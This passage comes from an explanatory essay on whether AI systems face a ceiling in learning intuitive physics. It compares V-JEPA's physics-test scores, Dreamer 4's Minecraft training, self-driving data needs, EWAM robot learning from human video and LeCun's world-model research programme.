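Researchers have not settled how to interpret any of these measures. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), from November, examines one of them, latent prediction error. The method works well enough in small simulated worlds. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a JEPA whose measured surprise rose consistently when an object jumped to another place. *PhysVista* (2026) found in October that models that answer questions about videos were good at identifying what a scene contained but still unreliable about its physics.

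### Thousands of times more video

The cleanest test of the ceiling claim would change only the amount of data. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) came close in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. They trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of head-camera video from three young children, including Sam, and compared it with networks trained on other collections.

| Network | Training video | Hours | Score on IntPhys 2 |
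|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Three children's head cameras | 472 | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly internet video | 1.73 million | 52% |
| VideoMAE | Children's head cameras | a few hundred | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Online tutorials | 128 | 54% |

V-JEPA 2 was trained on about 3,700 times as much video as the network trained on the children's recordings, and it scored two points higher. The network trained on the least video scored highest, though the differences are too small to mean much. The models also differed in size and design, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Even so, these results are not what one would expect if intuitive physics came from watching more video.

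Footage from a child's viewpoint did not help either, but this was a weak test. The cameras recorded about two hours a week and captured only what the children saw, not what they did. A toddler who drops a spoon can connect its fall with letting go, while the network received only a picture of a falling spoon. Su and colleagues suspect that the data fell short because it lacked information about a child's own actions and movements.

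### Practising inside a learned world

A program can also practise inside a model that predicts the results of actions. The Dreamer programs, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, do this for the video game Minecraft. Finding a diamond in Minecraft requires a long chain of steps, such as cutting wood, making tools and digging deep underground, and every game has a new landscape.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without learning from human players. Every trained copy found one within 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of continuous play at the game's 20 steps a second. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes, but already knows the game.

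*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, a program that learned to play Minecraft without playing the real game during training. It learned from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, including their key presses and mouse movements. It first learned a world model, which predicts the next images from the previous ones and the player's action. Then it learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would earn a reward. Finally, it practised inside the world model, trying out actions and strengthening the choices that led to predicted rewards. In the real game, it found diamonds in fewer than one game in a hundred, but no program trained only on recordings had found any before.

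An earlier OpenAI program, VPT, learned from 100 times as much recorded play as Dreamer 4 but did much worse. Dreamer 4 also needed few recordings of actions. With all 2,500 hours of video but the key presses for only 100 of them, it still learned most of what it could about the effects of actions. This is encouraging for training machines on ordinary video, which shows what happened but seldom records exactly what someone did to cause it.

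Byrnes objects that imagined practice is still practice. He describes a hypothetical version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, that plays 100 real games to learn the rules and 39,999,900 imagined ones. He would still count all 40 million when trying to understand how it learns. This is a fair objection to calling Dreamer 4 an efficient learner in the human sense. It matters less for the ceiling claim, because a company can supply imagined practice by buying more computing power.

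However, the benefit of practice depends on how accurate the world model is. Minecraft is made of blocks and follows simple rules. *The Flip Test* (2026) argues that models which predict video of more realistic scenes fail to learn the underlying state of the world. An agent that practises inside such a model could learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

### Twenty hours of driving lessons

LeCun compares self-driving cars with teenagers learning to drive. A teenager averaging 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles in 20 hours of lessons. By June 2026, according to the LessWrong post on the efficiency gap, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver, or some 330,000 times as far. Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion miles with its system steering and a person supervising.

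These figures do not measure how much data a network needs to learn to drive. Most of Waymo's 200 million miles come from carrying passengers, which began after the software could already drive. Companies also want their cars to drive far better than a new driver, so they collect millions of miles to find rare events that a teenager may not meet for years and may handle badly. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found that its cars had fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Networks can therefore learn to drive in those cities, although this took a great deal of data and engineering.

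The teenager's 20 hours are misleading too, because they follow 16 years of life. That comes to more than 90,000 waking hours of moving around, judging distances and watching traffic from the pavement and the back seat. Driving lessons only have to teach the controls and the rules. On this view, the teenager should be compared with a network already pretrained on a childhood's worth of experience.

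Byrnes accepts this but doubts that any general-purpose learner could yet learn from such a childhood. He argues that if one could, somebody would already have built a self-driving car that way, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

The LessWrong post argues that it would not be so easy, because the finished network has to fit into a car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. A leading language model typically runs on machines with about 70 times as much memory. If each brain connection counts as one parameter, the driver's brain is more than 4,000 times as large as any network that fits in that memory. More miles of driving data and better training can improve a small network only up to the limit set by its size.

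This explains why a car might need so much data to drive well, but not why nobody has trained a huge network in a data centre, where memory is plentiful, to drive a simulated car after 20 hours of lessons. The post's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari-playing program, could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person. Two years of continuous driving is roughly 900 times as long as a teenager's lessons, so most of the efficiency gap would remain even if this optimistic estimate were right.

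### Teaching robots with films of people

Robots lack the vast stock of ready-made examples that made language models possible. The internet is full of text and video but contains few records of the exact movements a robot arm should make, so someone usually has to create them by guiding the arm by hand or remote control. The obvious remedy is to learn as much as possible from video of people and use the expensive robot data only at the end of training.

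*World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. It could then plan movements for real robot arms without further training on the specific tasks. Meta reported that it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in settings it had not seen. The same model scored close to chance on IntPhys 2, so a representation can be good enough for moving objects without supporting a general understanding of hidden ones.

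*EWAM* (September 2026), from several Chinese universities and the company Yinwang, gives a more controlled comparison. It trained a network on about 2,084 hours of first-person video recorded by people, with measurements of their wrist movements, and then on 50 tasks with four types of simulated robot. When tested on a fifth type, the network succeeded in 66.9% of attempts. An identical network given only the same robot training succeeded in 36.2%.

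The experiment shows a large gain in success, but it held the amount of robot data constant, so it doesn't show how much robot data the human video could replace. A smaller trial with a real robot comes closer to measuring that. The researchers changed the tablecloth and cups after training and counted successes in ten attempts.

| Training data | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| 60 robot demonstrations | 1 |
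| 90 robot demonstrations | 2 |
| 60 robot and 30 human demonstrations | 2 |
| 60 robot and 1,000 human demonstrations | 6 |

Thirty human demonstrations apparently helped about as much as 30 robot ones, and the success rate had not levelled off at 1,000 demonstrations. But each row covers only ten attempts, so a difference of one success is not meaningful. In a separate pouring test, replacing a third of the 90 robot demonstrations with human ones lowered success from seven attempts in ten to six, or to four if the network had not first trained on human video.

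The study also shows how badly some robot networks have coped with new surroundings. Fast-WAM, a competitor of EWAM, succeeded in 77.8% of simulated attempts when the scenes were as tidy as those in training, but in only 1.9% when the scenes varied. EWAM fell only from 82.2% to 72.1%, so such a collapse is not a fundamental limit of these networks. The two networks differed in both pretraining data and design, and it is unclear which made the difference.

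Robots of this kind still do things that no child would. The EWAM robot failed outright only once in 40 attempts to pour beans from one cup into another, but that time it closed its grippers without picking up either cup and then made the pouring motion.

### LeCun's programme

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs in Paris. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He blames the reliance on text, and training methods that try to predict every detail, rather than a lack of data in general.

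In his alternative, a machine first learns an abstract world model from video, then learns how its own actions change the world, and finally uses the model to plan. To plan with V-JEPA 2, a robot converts its current view and a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a plate, into abstract representations. It predicts the representation that each of many possible sequences of movements would lead to. It then carries out the first movement of the sequence that ends closest to the goal, and repeats the process with a new view. A new task requires only a new goal picture, so the robot needs no task-specific reward.

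The planning results support LeCun's view that a model of consequences is useful. The case for predicting representations instead of images is weaker than it was in early 2025, when V-JEPA far outscored VideoMAEv2 on IntPhys. Cosmos, which predicts compressed video, later came within two points of V-JEPA 2 on that test. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, networks built to generate video did about as well on IntPhys 2 as those that learn only representations. Dreamer 4 also learned to plan how to get a diamond, with a world model that generates images.

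In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (March 2026), Dupoux, LeCun and Malik argue that today's models learn "essentially nothing" once people start using them. Engineers do the learning for them by choosing and cleaning the data, deciding when to switch from one training method to another, and building a new model when the world changes. Toddlers direct their own learning. Given a new toy, a toddler may poke at it, watch another child, listen to an adult's instructions or think about what to try next.

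Dupoux and colleagues divide learning into two systems. *System A* learns by observation, as infants do when they get better at telling apart the sounds of their own language. *System B* learns by action, as children do when they roll, crawl and fall over before they walk. In AI, self-supervised learning corresponds to System A and reinforcement learning to System B. Each has a weakness that the other could correct. A system that only observes cannot choose what to look at next and has trouble distinguishing causes from coincidences, while one that only acts needs an enormous number of attempts because it starts with no information about which actions are worth trying.

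They propose a third component, *System M*, that would decide from moment to moment what to attend to and which kind of learning to use. They suggest finding good starting points for all three components through an outer search modelled on evolution, in which each trial is one simulated lifetime. This resembles Zador's account of learning inside evolution and would share its drawback, since searching over whole lifetimes could take a huge amount of computation.

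The paper also argues that a larger training set cannot solve the problem, because real life keeps changing and always contains cases that no training set covers. This is convincing for a system that stores what it has seen, like Chollet's lookup table, but less so for one that can work out a new case from a few observations, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games without any change to its parameters. The paper is a research plan and does not test whether a machine with Systems A, B and M would do better.

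### A ceiling or the wrong data

If physical common sense had a general limit, progress should stop even as suitable data increases. The comparison of video models comes closest to showing this, since a few thousand times more video made no difference. A shortage of video cannot explain the result, because video is abundant. This is good evidence that networks like V-JEPA, with a memory of a few seconds and no actions of their own, will not acquire intuitive physics by training on more video of the same kind. But Su and colleagues tested only a few designs, and the limit may come from the memory or the training method.

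For machines that act, the evidence points to a shortage of data that records both what someone did and what happened as a result. Robot success was still rising when the human demonstrations used for EWAM ran out, and varied data helped with robots and surroundings new to the network. A child produces such data all day, but developers have to stage it, simulate it or reconstruct it from films of people's hands. Even the 2,084 hours used for EWAM amount to about four months of one person's waking life.
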